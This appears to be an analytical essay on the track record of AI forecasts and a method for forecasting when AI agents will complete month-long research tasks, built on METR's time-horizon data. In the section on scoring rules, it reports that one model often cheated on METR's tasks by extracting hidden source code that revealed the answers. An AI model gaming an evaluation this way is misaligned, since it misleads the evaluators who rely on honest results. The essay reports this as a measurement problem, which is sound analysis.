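If AI researchers forecast badly because they lack practice, people with practice should do better. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock helped to found, tested this in 2022 with a tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants included 89 *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, and 80 experts on the threats. They worked in teams, argued with one another and revised their estimates.

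Four of their questions about AI could be settled by the middle of 2025. Three were about the best model's score by then on a standard test: MATH (competition problems for school students), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). The fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI systems first reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The institute later calculated the probability each group had given to the actual outcomes.

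| Outcome by mid-2025 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. Multiplying their four probabilities together gives about 3 in 100,000, but this overstates their failure because all four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved. Their errors were closer to one large surprise than four separate ones.

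The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of leading AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and high-performing forecasters every month, according to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). This panel also underestimated AI progress on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. Its median forecast was 14 per cent, and AI has already reached 33 per cent.

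Todd, who sits on the panel, scored its forecasts and his own in October 2026. He had predicted a score of 23 per cent on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, well above the average panellist's forecast, and he gives the actual score as 53 per cent by the end of 2025. That differs from the figure of 33 per cent, perhaps because the two cover different sets of problems, but the panel's average forecast was less than half of either figure.

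Such ratios understate the error when a score gets close to 100 per cent. Todd predicted 32 per cent by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and AI had reached 94 per cent by September. The result is about three times the forecast, and no forecast of 32 per cent could ever have been more than about three times too low. A better measure is the odds, the share of problems solved divided by the share unsolved:

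odds = s / (1 − s)

The forecast corresponds to odds of 0.47 and the outcome to odds of 15.7, which is 33 times higher. On the same measure, the panel's 14 per cent against 33 per cent is off by a factor of three. Todd says he had not fully appreciated this at the time. On a curve of this kind, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as a rise from 10 to 20 per cent.

Forecasts of how people would use AI were closer. Most of the panel expected AI to assist with 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7 per cent. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading AI companies, would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters also expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none. He thinks he may have been too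 optimistic only in his own revenue forecast, a median of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026, though he says the outcome is still within his range. Among the groups he compared, only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, by a small margin.

### A premise about programmers

These forecasters all predicted dates and scores for things that someone else had listed. In 2013, the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne instead estimated that 47 per cent of American workers were in occupations at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two.

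They and a group of machine learning researchers first labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then fitted a statistical model to nine features of those jobs and used it to rate 702 occupations. The features stood for three abilities that they thought would be hard to automate: handling objects in untidy places, creativity, and dealing with people. The model therefore rated jobs that required originality or a knowledge of the fine arts as safer from automation.

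Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, quotes the paper's statement of the idea behind the model, that a computer's tasks depend on "the ability of a programmer to write a set of procedures or rules". The quotation makes Frey and Osborne sound more old-fashioned than they were, because they also argued that machine learning with enough data would take over a good deal of non-routine work. But they still thought somebody had to specify the problem and say what counted as success.

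Language models learn tasks without anyone specifying them one by one. Developers train them to predict the next word in a vast amount of unlabelled text, and the models pick up translation, programming and essay writing along the way. Frey and Osborne's model rated some work as safe from automation because it was creative, but that work was among the first that AI could partly do.

Replacing 47 per cent with a better number would not have helped, because the model would still have ranked the occupations in the wrong order. At least part of the missing concept already existed and was overlooked. In 2003, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had described a neural network that learned to predict words from plain text. But nobody seems to have stated by 2013 that a large enough network of this kind would acquire dozens of skills that its makers had not planned.

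Erdil thinks forecasters have kept making this mistake. Between 2012 and 2019 the most successful AI systems learned from labelled examples, so economists began to describe AI as a machine for making predictions cheaply. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do, which left out answering questions, reading comprehension, generating images, programming and mathematics. In both cases people assumed that future AI would be a better version of current AI.

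Erdil's latest example is a 2024 forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expected AI to raise American output by about 0.7 per cent over ten years. Erdil reconstructs the calculation roughly as follows. Language models could affect 20 per cent of tasks, and automation would be profitable for 23 per cent of those, which leaves 4.6 per cent of all tasks. Labour savings of 30 per cent, on tasks where labour is half the cost, reduce their total cost by 15 per cent. That raises productivity on those tasks by 1/0.85 − 1, or 17.6 per cent. Multiplying that by the 4.6 per cent share of tasks gives about 0.8 per cent.

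Each input describes the AI of about 2023. The formula has no term for tasks that AI could not do then but might learn to do by 2034. If the affected share rose from 20 per cent to 60, the formula would give 2.4 per cent, so the omission would look like a number set too low. Acemoglu may still be right, since new abilities can take many years to affect output. Erdil's criticism also remains a forecast until 2034.

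### Whether anyone asked about chatbots, reasoning and agents

Three kinds of system have mattered most since 2022. General-purpose chatbots answer questions on any subject. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. Agents use tools, such as a web browser or a programmer's workspace, to carry out jobs with many steps. The table marks each one the same way as the forecasts of the 1960s. It includes one forecast written as a story, *What 2026 Looks Like*, published in August 2021 by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became a researcher at OpenAI.

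| Concept | AI Impacts milestones, 2016 and 2022 | Four scored tournament questions, 2022 | *What 2026 Looks Like*, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbot | Function only | Function only | Named |
| Reasoning model | Absent | Absent | Function only |
| Tool-using agent | Absent | Absent | Named |

Grace's list has separate milestones for answering factual questions, answering questions of opinion, writing an essay and writing a short program, and nothing on it suggests that one product, a chatbot, would do them all. The MMLU test comes a little closer to that idea because it tests one model on 57 subjects. The nearest thing to an agent on Grace's list is a machine that provides telephone banking as well as a person does, which a generous scorer might count as one.

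All three ideas were in print by the summer of 2022. In 2021 Google presented a chatbot that could talk about almost anything, and that December OpenAI described a model that looked up its answers with a web browser. In January 2022 Google researchers showed that models solve more problems when they write out the intermediate steps. Grace's questions missed these concepts, but she had a good reason for leaving them out. She had to keep the questions the same as in 2016 to compare the answers, and that comparison revealed how poorly the surveyed researchers had predicted dates.

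She and her colleagues later added to it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the October 2023 survey, includes the agent tasks of building a payment website from scratch and of downloading and fine-tuning a language model without help. The researchers surveyed gave each at least an even chance of happening by 2028.

The One Hundred Year Study on AI, in which a panel of experts reviews the field every five years, provides a second list of important developments. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) summarises its latest report. The panel names mathematics, software and the creative industries as fields that AI is transforming, and Grace's 32 milestones include something from each. The panel also names cybersecurity, military AI and the loss of trust in photographs and recordings. Grace's milestones include no cyberattacks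 or weapons, and the closest they have to a faked recording is a synthetic voice or an imitation of Taylor Swift. Her list therefore covers AI's possible capabilities much better than the possible uses people might make of them.

### Two forecasts written as stories

Missing concepts are easier to find in stories about the future than in survey answers, because a story's writer has to decide what people will build and buy. A survey respondent can say when machines will match people without saying how.

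In *What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo made his forecasts year by year. He predicted that companies would turn language models into chatbots in 2022, and that people would find them erratic but enjoy them enough to pay for them. ChatGPT appeared that November. He also expected programmers to chain many model calls together into "bureaucracies" to solve problems in stages, which is why he gets partial credit for reasoning models in the table. For 2025 he described language models trained by trial and reward to pursue goals, and for 2026 he described assistants that do serious paid work, which is close to what companies now sell as agents.

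He did less well on dates than on concepts. He expected AI to play the negotiation game Diplomacy at the level of human experts in 2025, but Meta's program Cicero was already beating most of its human opponents in 2022. He thought excitement about AI would fade in 2024, but investment climbed steeply that year. He also expected propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into separate territories, which has not happened on the scale he described.

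The essay has the best coverage of any AI forecast here, and it shows that a well-informed person could name these concepts five years ahead. But as with Leinster's story, people reread it because it did well.

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation speeds up development of the next. Its inclusion of chatbots, reasoning models and agents doesn't count as a successful forecast, because all three were already on sale. So far, graders have mostly compared the pace of real events with the scenario's. When the authors reviewed their predictions for 2025, they judged that events had moved at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and they later revised this towards 75 per cent.

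The scenario has AI outperforming the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. If progress had stayed at 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, this would happen after 35 months, in March 2028. At 75 per cent, it would happen after about 31 months, in the autumn of 2027. Either delay would be a small error in a forecast that many readers in 2025 thought absurd.

People who grade their own forecasts have an interest in the result, so outside checks are worth more. Todd tested one figure, the scenario's forecast that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year at that point, 1.7 times as much. He puts the overall pace at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's, but he takes that range from the authors' own August 2026 update. He also points out that the scenario described the single most likely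 course of events, and that its authors' median dates were later.

Those medians have moved a lot. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) said that the forecasters' timelines "haven't changed much". Three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) said that AI would probably surpass human AI researchers in 2027.

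Lifland and colleagues changed their minds mainly because METR estimated in a report that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, and that perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration was due to AI. They take this to mean that AI is multiplying the pace by 1.7 (about 2^0.8), which would put the acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, their own models had put the chance of this at less than 4 per cent.

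METR would not be surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times, so with the same 80 per cent share, AI's contribution could be anything from 1.2 to 2.4. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but that the company removed the most important evidence from the published report as proprietary. One sceptic said the report "is missing too much". An Anthropic co-founder agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know by how much. Until someone can check the evidence, the forecast in *AI 2027* could be anything from a little too fast to a little too slow.

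### Which error was larger

| Forecast | Horizon of what has come due | Direction of error | Larger error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | 13 years so far | Wrong occupations | Missing concept |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Up to ten years | Too slow on language, too fast on games | Missing concept, except in mathematics |
| *What 2026 Looks Like*, 2021 | Five years | Mixed | Quantity |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | Four years or less | Too slow | Quantity |
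| Tournament, 2022 | Three years | Too slow | Quantity |
| Standing panel | About one year | Too slow | Quantity |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | 19 months | Slightly too fast, possibly now too slow | Quantity |

The two AI Impacts surveys went wrong in different ways, although they asked about the same milestones. In 2016 the researchers surveyed dated most of the milestones that have come due to within a few years. Correct dates would have added little, and readers would still not have expected a single product to meet five of the milestones at once. In 2022 the main error was in the dates. Anyone told that five different language milestones would be met within three months could have guessed that one system was about to meet them all.

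It is less certain that the tournament forecasters' errors were about quantity. When a question asks only for a score, a forecaster who lacks a concept will write down a number that is too low, like the imagined forecaster of 1871 who had no idea of electronics. The four questions help to separate the two kinds of error, though only roughly. GPT-4 scored 86 per cent on MMLU in March 2023, before reasoning models existed, so the superforecasters underestimated progress on that test even with methods they knew. A missing concept probably explains part of their error on the Olympiad, however. The systems that reached gold standard in 2025 worked through each problem at length, and the superforecasters gave this result the least probability.

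Most of this record is too short to say much about long-range forecasting. The panel and *AI 2027* have been running for less than two years, and the tournament results came three years after the forecasts. They are evidence about how quickly people adjust to a fast trend. Only Frey and Osborne's forecast and the 2016 milestones dated to 2026 have reached a horizon of ten years, and in both the missing concept caused more error than the wrong numbers did. Two cases are not many, but this is what one would expect if new concepts take time to appear.

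The long-range forecasts of mathematics seem to be an exception, because what they predicted for 2054 and 2066 may already have happened. But they are a biased sample. A forecast of 2054 can be shown to be too late as soon as the predicted event happens, but nobody can show that it was too early until 2054 has passed. So almost every long-range AI forecast that is settled before its date will be one that underestimated progress.

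## How to forecast advanced AI while allowing for both errors

A forecaster of advanced AI can allow for both wrong quantities and missing concepts by working in this order:

1. Extend the best available trend to get a first date.
2. Ask whether the trend measures the thing the forecast is about.
3. Reserve some probability for outcomes that are not on the list.
4. Judge whether unknown concepts would bring the date forward or put it back.
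5. State the question by function, and decide in advance what would change the answer and when to look again.

The procedure suits the question of when AI systems will complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate. METR's time horizon provides a trend, and the answer matters because a system that could do a month of research unaided might take over much of AI development. The forecast covers only a few years, well short of long-range, but forecasters will soon be able to check how well each step worked.

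### Extending METR's trend

METR pays skilled programmers and researchers to attempt its tasks, and uses the average of their successful times as each task's length. An AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its success rate:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

p is the chance of success on a task of length t, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which p is one half.

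In January, METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, at 320 minutes. A month of work is 167 hours by METR's count, or about 10,000 minutes, which is 31 times as long, or almost exactly five doublings. METR gives three doubling times, depending on where the trend starts.

METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). Faisal (2026) summarizes The Information's account of the report in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, a working month of about 160 hours is two doublings away. The last column below counts from September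 2026, when OpenAI began to release Astra.

| Trend since | Days per doubling | Month-long tasks, from 320 minutes in November 2025 | Month-long tasks, from 40 hours in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 89 | February 2027 | March 2027 |
| 2023 | 131 | September 2027 | End of May 2027 |
| 2019 | 196 | Summer 2028 | October 2027 |

The new figure fits the faster trends better. The horizon in September would have been about 48 hours if it had doubled every 89 days, and about 14 hours if it had doubled every 196 days. However, METR had changed its tasks in between, and that alone can shift the trend. When it enlarged its set of tasks in January, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

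A small error in the starting point changes the forecast date only slightly. Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure penalised steep curves, so the strongest models' success-rate curves fell too gently and crossed 50 per cent at too long a task length. Correcting this lowered recent horizons by up to 20 per cent, according to METR (2026). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, based on METR's data file as accessed in October, puts Opus 4.5's horizon at about 4.9 hours, down from 5.3. That delays the forecast date by 11 days on the fastest trend and 24 on the slowest.

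The larger uncertainty comes from a shortage of long tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks METR had before November. None of those tasks was longer than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31 it estimated at eight hours or more. *How to game the METR plot* points out that progress in 2025 was between one and four hours, a range with only 14 tasks in the original set. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update adds much longer tasks.

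Scoring rules can matter even more. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the answer. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those attempts were excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considers none of these figures robust. Under the most generous rule, AI passed the one-month mark in June 2026. The lowest and highest figures are 4.6 doublings apart, or 13 months of progress on the fastest trend and two and a half years on the slowest.

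The forecast date also depends on the required success rate. Metavert lists Claude Opus 4.6 as handling 12-hour tasks at 50 per cent success and 70-minute tasks at 80 per cent, a difference of a factor of about ten. If that factor stays the same, AI will reach month-long tasks at 80 per cent about 3.4 doublings later than at 50 per cent, which adds ten months on the fastest trend and 22 on the slowest.

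Finally, the trend may have the wrong form. In a post on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) mentions a good argument that artificial general intelligence would have an infinite time horizon, so growth must eventually become faster than exponential. Suppose the first doubling takes 196 days and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. Five doublings then take 803 days instead of 980, a difference of about six months. But the horizon becomes infinite after 1,960 days, in 2031, whereas under steady doubling it always remains finite. Using the wrong form would therefore cause a modest error in a forecast over months but make a forecast over decades useless.

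### Test tasks and laboratory work

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can check the answers. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) says that in ordinary work, one job depends on another, goals change along the way, and people may disagree about whether the work was done well. METR's post on limitations adds that most month-long projects require collaboration, which none of METR's tasks involve, and calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught" for this reason. METR also found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require using a computer by sight.

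The November update included some tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tried on Epoch AI's own work met the standard the institute expects of employees.

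OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides better evidence by estimating how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. It also varied with the kind of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

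These four percentages are enough for a rough second forecast. I placed each group of tasks at its middle length, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and drew METR's curve through the two success rates for each month. The 50 per cent horizon is then about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. A one-month horizon is 6.2 doublings beyond October's, so at that pace agents would reach it in spring 2029, about two years later than on METR's faster trends.

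In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam draws a stronger conclusion from the same company's data. He estimates that agents complete tasks of about 16 minutes 80 per cent of the time at OpenAI, and tasks of about nine minutes at Google. Estimates on METR's scale are 33 and 41 times longer. He also finds that this task length has grown much more slowly at OpenAI than forecasters expected. The rough curves also show slow growth, from 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. At that rate, agents would need about 15 more years to complete month-long tasks 80 per cent of the time.

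That last figure extrapolates very far from two data points, and even the spring 2029 date is a forecast 31 months ahead from a seven-month record. The error formula for trends shows that a wrong growth rate causes most of the error in such a case. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also reports OpenAI's warning that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. If they now hand over harder work, the true progress is faster than it looks. An OpenAI researcher also knows his own project, so he may get more done in an hour than METR's contractors, who start with no background.

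Naam is right that METR's chart is a poor guide to how much work a laboratory can hand over to AI today. That doesn't make the chart wrong, because METR never claimed to measure this. Naam and METR are addressing different questions, and forecasters should say which one they mean. The rest of this example is about laboratory work, because that is what would change the pace of AI development.

### Reserving probability for outcomes not on the list

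So far the forecast considers only how fast a known trend will continue. A *catch-all* is the probability that a forecaster reserves for outcomes he has not listed. Statisticians have a method for estimating something similar, which Alan Turing devised during wartime codebreaking and his colleague I. J. Good published in 1953. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is

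number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ total number of observations

Suppose a forecaster collects 40 failed forecasts and sorts them by what went wrong. In 15 the costs fell at an unexpected rate, in 12 people did not want the product, and in nine a government intervened. The other four each failed for a reason that appears only once. The chance that the next failure will have a reason not yet on his list is 4/40, or 10 per cent. If he is still finding many reasons for the first time, there are probably more he has not seen.

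The estimate assumes that observations are drawn independently from an unchanging population, as when a naturalist catches butterflies in one wood. Technological history differs in at least three ways. First, each invention happens only once, so in a list of six great inventions every kind appears exactly once. The formula then gives a 100 per cent chance that the next will be new, which is true but unhelpful. Second, each invention makes others possible, so the population changes. Third, the forecaster decides what counts as a kind. If he treats the nine government interventions as nine separate reasons, the estimate rises from 10 per cent to 13/40, or 32.5 per cent, although the failures are the same.

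Sorting reasons for failure is still more sensible than sorting inventions, because reasons do recur. But even a good estimate gives only the chance of a surprise, without saying how much it will matter. The size of the catch-all is therefore a judgement. For month-long laboratory tasks, a forecaster might divide his probability like this:

| Path | Time per doubling | Date reached | Probability |
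|---|---|---|---|
| METR's latest rate | 3.6 months | Late summer 2028 | 25% |
| Rate on OpenAI's own tasks | 5 months | Spring 2029 | 35% |
| METR's trend since 2019 | 6.4 months | Early 2030 | 20% |
| Catch-all | Unknown | Some other date, or never | 20% |

When the forecaster later thinks of a new possibility, he has to give it a probability and adjust the others. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this, called *reverse Bayesianism*. Under this rule, becoming aware of a new possibility should leave the ratios between the old probabilities unchanged. Suppose he realises that insurers might refuse to cover companies whose agents work for weeks without review. He gives this 10 per cent and leaves the catch-all at 20, because thinking of one new possibility is no reason to expect fewer surprises. The three listed paths must then shrink from 80 per cent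 to 70 between them, so he multiplies each by 7/8. They become about 22, 31 and 17.5 per cent, still in the ratio of 25 to 35 to 20.

He could instead have taken the 10 per cent from the catch-all, which would have left the probabilities of the listed paths unchanged. In a later paper, Karni and Vierø extended their theory to people who expect to discover things they can't yet describe, and allowed that expectation to rise or fall.

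The rule stops a forecaster from using a new idea as an excuse to favour the path he already preferred, but it works only if the new idea has no bearing on the old ones. Someone who learned about reasoning models in 2024 usually also learned how well they did on mathematics problems, and those results made fast progress more likely than slow progress. He should have changed the ratios because of those results, as he would for any other evidence. It is often hard to separate a new idea from the evidence that comes with it.

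### Which way unknown concepts push the date

Advanced AI can arrive sooner than forecast if a new concept makes systems better than the trend predicts. It can also arrive later if the trend depends on a concept that nobody has found. Some critics of current AI, including the researchers Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, think language models will never lead to artificial general intelligence without a basic change in how the systems work.

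Alexander accepts this for the sake of argument in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, and denies that it makes AGI distant. He lists the landmarks on the way to current models as neural networks (1950s), networks with several layers (1967), modern deep learning (2010), the transformer design behind language models (2017), chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) and test-time compute (2024). He then applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted T years will probably last about T more. In its usual form, the chance that it lasts at least another t years is

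T / (T + t)

The transformer came nine years ago, so the formula gives an even chance of another change as big within nine years and a 25 per cent chance within three. Deep learning came 16 years ago, so the formula gives a 25 per cent chance of another change that big within a little over five years. Alexander concludes that even someone who expects a new paradigm should give it a 25 per cent chance of arriving within three to five years, about as soon as other people expect AGI from language models alone.

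He also thinks a new paradigm would spread quickly. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer, but developers spent most of that time building up the necessary computation, which they now have. If language models stopped improving, he expects there would be a few months of confusion while the companies tried proposals they already have "lying around", and then progress would resume where it stopped.

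Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has worked on the theory of AI alignment, took a very different view in 2023. He thinks people will probably build AGI by combining significant ideas about intelligence, several of which are still missing. In his view, each idea tends to depend on earlier ones, and they come from a few exceptional thinkers, so more money and computation do little to speed them up. He gave AGI a 3 to 10 per cent chance of arriving within the next 10 to 15 years, with a median of about 2075, and stressed that these numbers were rough guesses.

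He argues that impressive performance misleads people about how close AGI is. When people write sensibly about a branch of mathematics, we can infer that they could adapt its ideas to a new problem. That inference fails for language models because their developers have optimised them for tasks that are short, easy to score and well covered by data. Models have since solved research problems in mathematics, which counts against the stronger versions of his claim. But their failures on METR's judgement tasks are the kind of gap he described.

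Much of the disagreement is about how many ideas are missing. Neither Alexander nor Benson-Tilsen can count them, because nobody has had them yet. If important ideas arrive independently, one every five years on average, the chance of getting at least one in the next ten years is 86 per cent. If AGI needs five, the chance of getting them all in that time is 5 per cent. Alexander's formula covers the first case, and Benson-Tilsen's estimate falls within the range of the second.

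They also differ about what kind of concept is missing. Companies can already have proposals to draw on only if the missing concepts are overlooked ones, which have been published but not yet tried at scale. Benson-Tilsen expects the missing concepts to be unformed. Between a quarter and a half of the gaps in the 1960s forecasts involved overlooked concepts, which gives some support to both views.

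Alexander expects AI itself to speed up the search, but the evidence so far is mixed. According to iXBT, OpenAI's staff told the company that the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra still came mostly from people. Those who worked on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas. Some who worked on the first stage said they had developed solutions with an agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas.

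For month-long laboratory tasks, most of the 20 per cent catch-all should go to later dates. Chatbots and test-time compute arrived during the period METR's trend covers, so the trend already includes their effect, and new concepts may have to keep coming just to sustain the present rate. Also, the fastest listed path ends in less than two years, so a surprise can bring the date forward by only a year or so but can delay it indefinitely. A forecaster might put 5 percentage points on dates before late summer 2028 and 15 on dates after 2030 or never.

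### When a forecast multiplies its steps

Some forecasters list everything that must happen instead of using a catch-all. In a 2023 essay for an Open Philanthropy competition, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders asked whether AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. They broke the question into ten steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had succeeded.

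| Step | Their estimate | If the step has a 30% chance of proving unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 72% |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% | 58% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 41% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots | 60% | 72% |
| Chip and power production grow enormously | 46% | 62% |
| Regulation does not stop it | 70% | 70% |
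| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 90% |
| War does not stop it | 70% | 70% |
| Pandemics do not stop it | 90% | 90% |
| Economic depression does not stop it | 95% | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** | **2.9%** |

Multiplying their estimates gives 0.4 per cent. The method is clear, and it reminds optimists that many things have to go right. But it treats the ten steps as the only path. If a step might prove unnecessary, its factor should be the chance that it succeeds or something else replaces it.

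The last column shows what happens if each of the first five steps has a 30 per cent chance of proving unnecessary whenever it would otherwise have failed. The 30 per cent figure is invented, but it raises the total sevenfold without changing the original estimates of whether each step would succeed. A 5 per cent chance of reaching advanced AI by some path not on the list would contribute more than ten times as much as the whole calculation.

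Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could fairly answer that their steps follow from their demanding definition. For example, AI can hardly do nearly all valuable work without robots. They could also say that an unlisted obstacle would lower their total of 0.4 per cent, but it could lower it by at most 0.4 percentage points, and the total could rise by much more than that. When multiplying the probabilities of a list of steps gives a very small result, the chance that the list is incomplete usually matters more than the numbers in it.

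### Planning the revisions

A forecaster who asks when a *language model* will do month-long tasks has assumed what kind of system will do them. He can avoid this by describing only the function, for example by asking, "By what date will AI systems complete at least half of the month-long research tasks that an AI company's staff give them, to a standard the staff accept, without help and without cheating?" This remains a good question even if the system is a kind nobody has yet imagined.

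The forecaster should also write down in advance what would change his mind, because an awkward result is easy to explain away after seeing it. For an early test, he can use the listed paths' predictions that agents will reach 50 per cent success on OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks in March, May and July 2027 respectively.

| Observation | Revision |
|---|---|
| Success on OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks reaches 50% by March 2027 | Move probability to the fastest path |
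| It is still below 50% in autumn 2027 | Treat all three listed paths as too fast |
| METR's staff find tests designed by AI useful | Expect the gap between tests and laboratory work to narrow |
| Researchers credit AI with most of the key ideas behind a new model | Give more of the catch-all to early dates |
| A new kind of system beats language models with the same computation | Add it as a path and change the ratios if its results justify it |

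The first review should come in March 2027, the second in July and the third in the autumn, with one every six months after that. Without fixed dates, a forecaster may revise only when the news is exciting and miss a stalled trend, which at first looks as if nothing has happened.

METR estimated in November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which is a good test of how far to revise a forecast. If laboratory work everywhere sped up that much from October 2026, the middle path would take about 16 months instead of 31 and end in early 2028. With METR's full range for the speedup, 1.3 to 3 times, the end date could fall between August 2027 and October 2028.

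A smaller revision is wiser. METR says that the index behind its estimate covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR is confident that faster growth in computation did not cause the acceleration, but Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. The speed-up looks much smaller at OpenAI, whose own version of Epoch's capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, iXBT reports, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. A forecaster might move 5 or 10 percentage points of probability from the slowest path to the fastest and wait for the March figures.

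### Whether the forecast is too wide to use

The example gives a 30 per cent chance that AI will be able to do month-long laboratory tasks by the end of 2028, 65 per cent by the end of 2029 and 85 per cent by the end of 2030. A manager who needs a date might complain that this is no use to him.

But a date can lead him to a worse decision. Suppose his company is considering whether to spend $10 million on a system for checking long pieces of AI work. The system takes two years to build, and the company would lose $50 million if agents became capable of such work by the end of 2028 and the system wasn't ready. Building is worthwhile if the chance of agents reaching that level by then is above 20 per cent. The forecaster puts it at 30 per cent, so he should build. If the forecaster had given him only the most likely date, spring 2029, he would have concluded he could wait.

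The width of a forecast matters only when different values within its range would lead to different decisions. If the system cost $2 million, he should build it at any probability above 4 per cent, and few people would dispute that. If it cost $20 million, the threshold would be 40 per cent, and he could reasonably wait for the first review before committing.

The complaint is stronger when the probability is close to the threshold. The 30 per cent depends on weights that another careful forecaster might set differently, and if he arrived at 15 per cent, the advice about the $10 million system would reverse. More arithmetic won't settle which weights are right. The manager can look for a cheaper first stage, such as three months of design work that leaves the larger decision until after March. If there isn't one, he has to choose without much help from the forecast.
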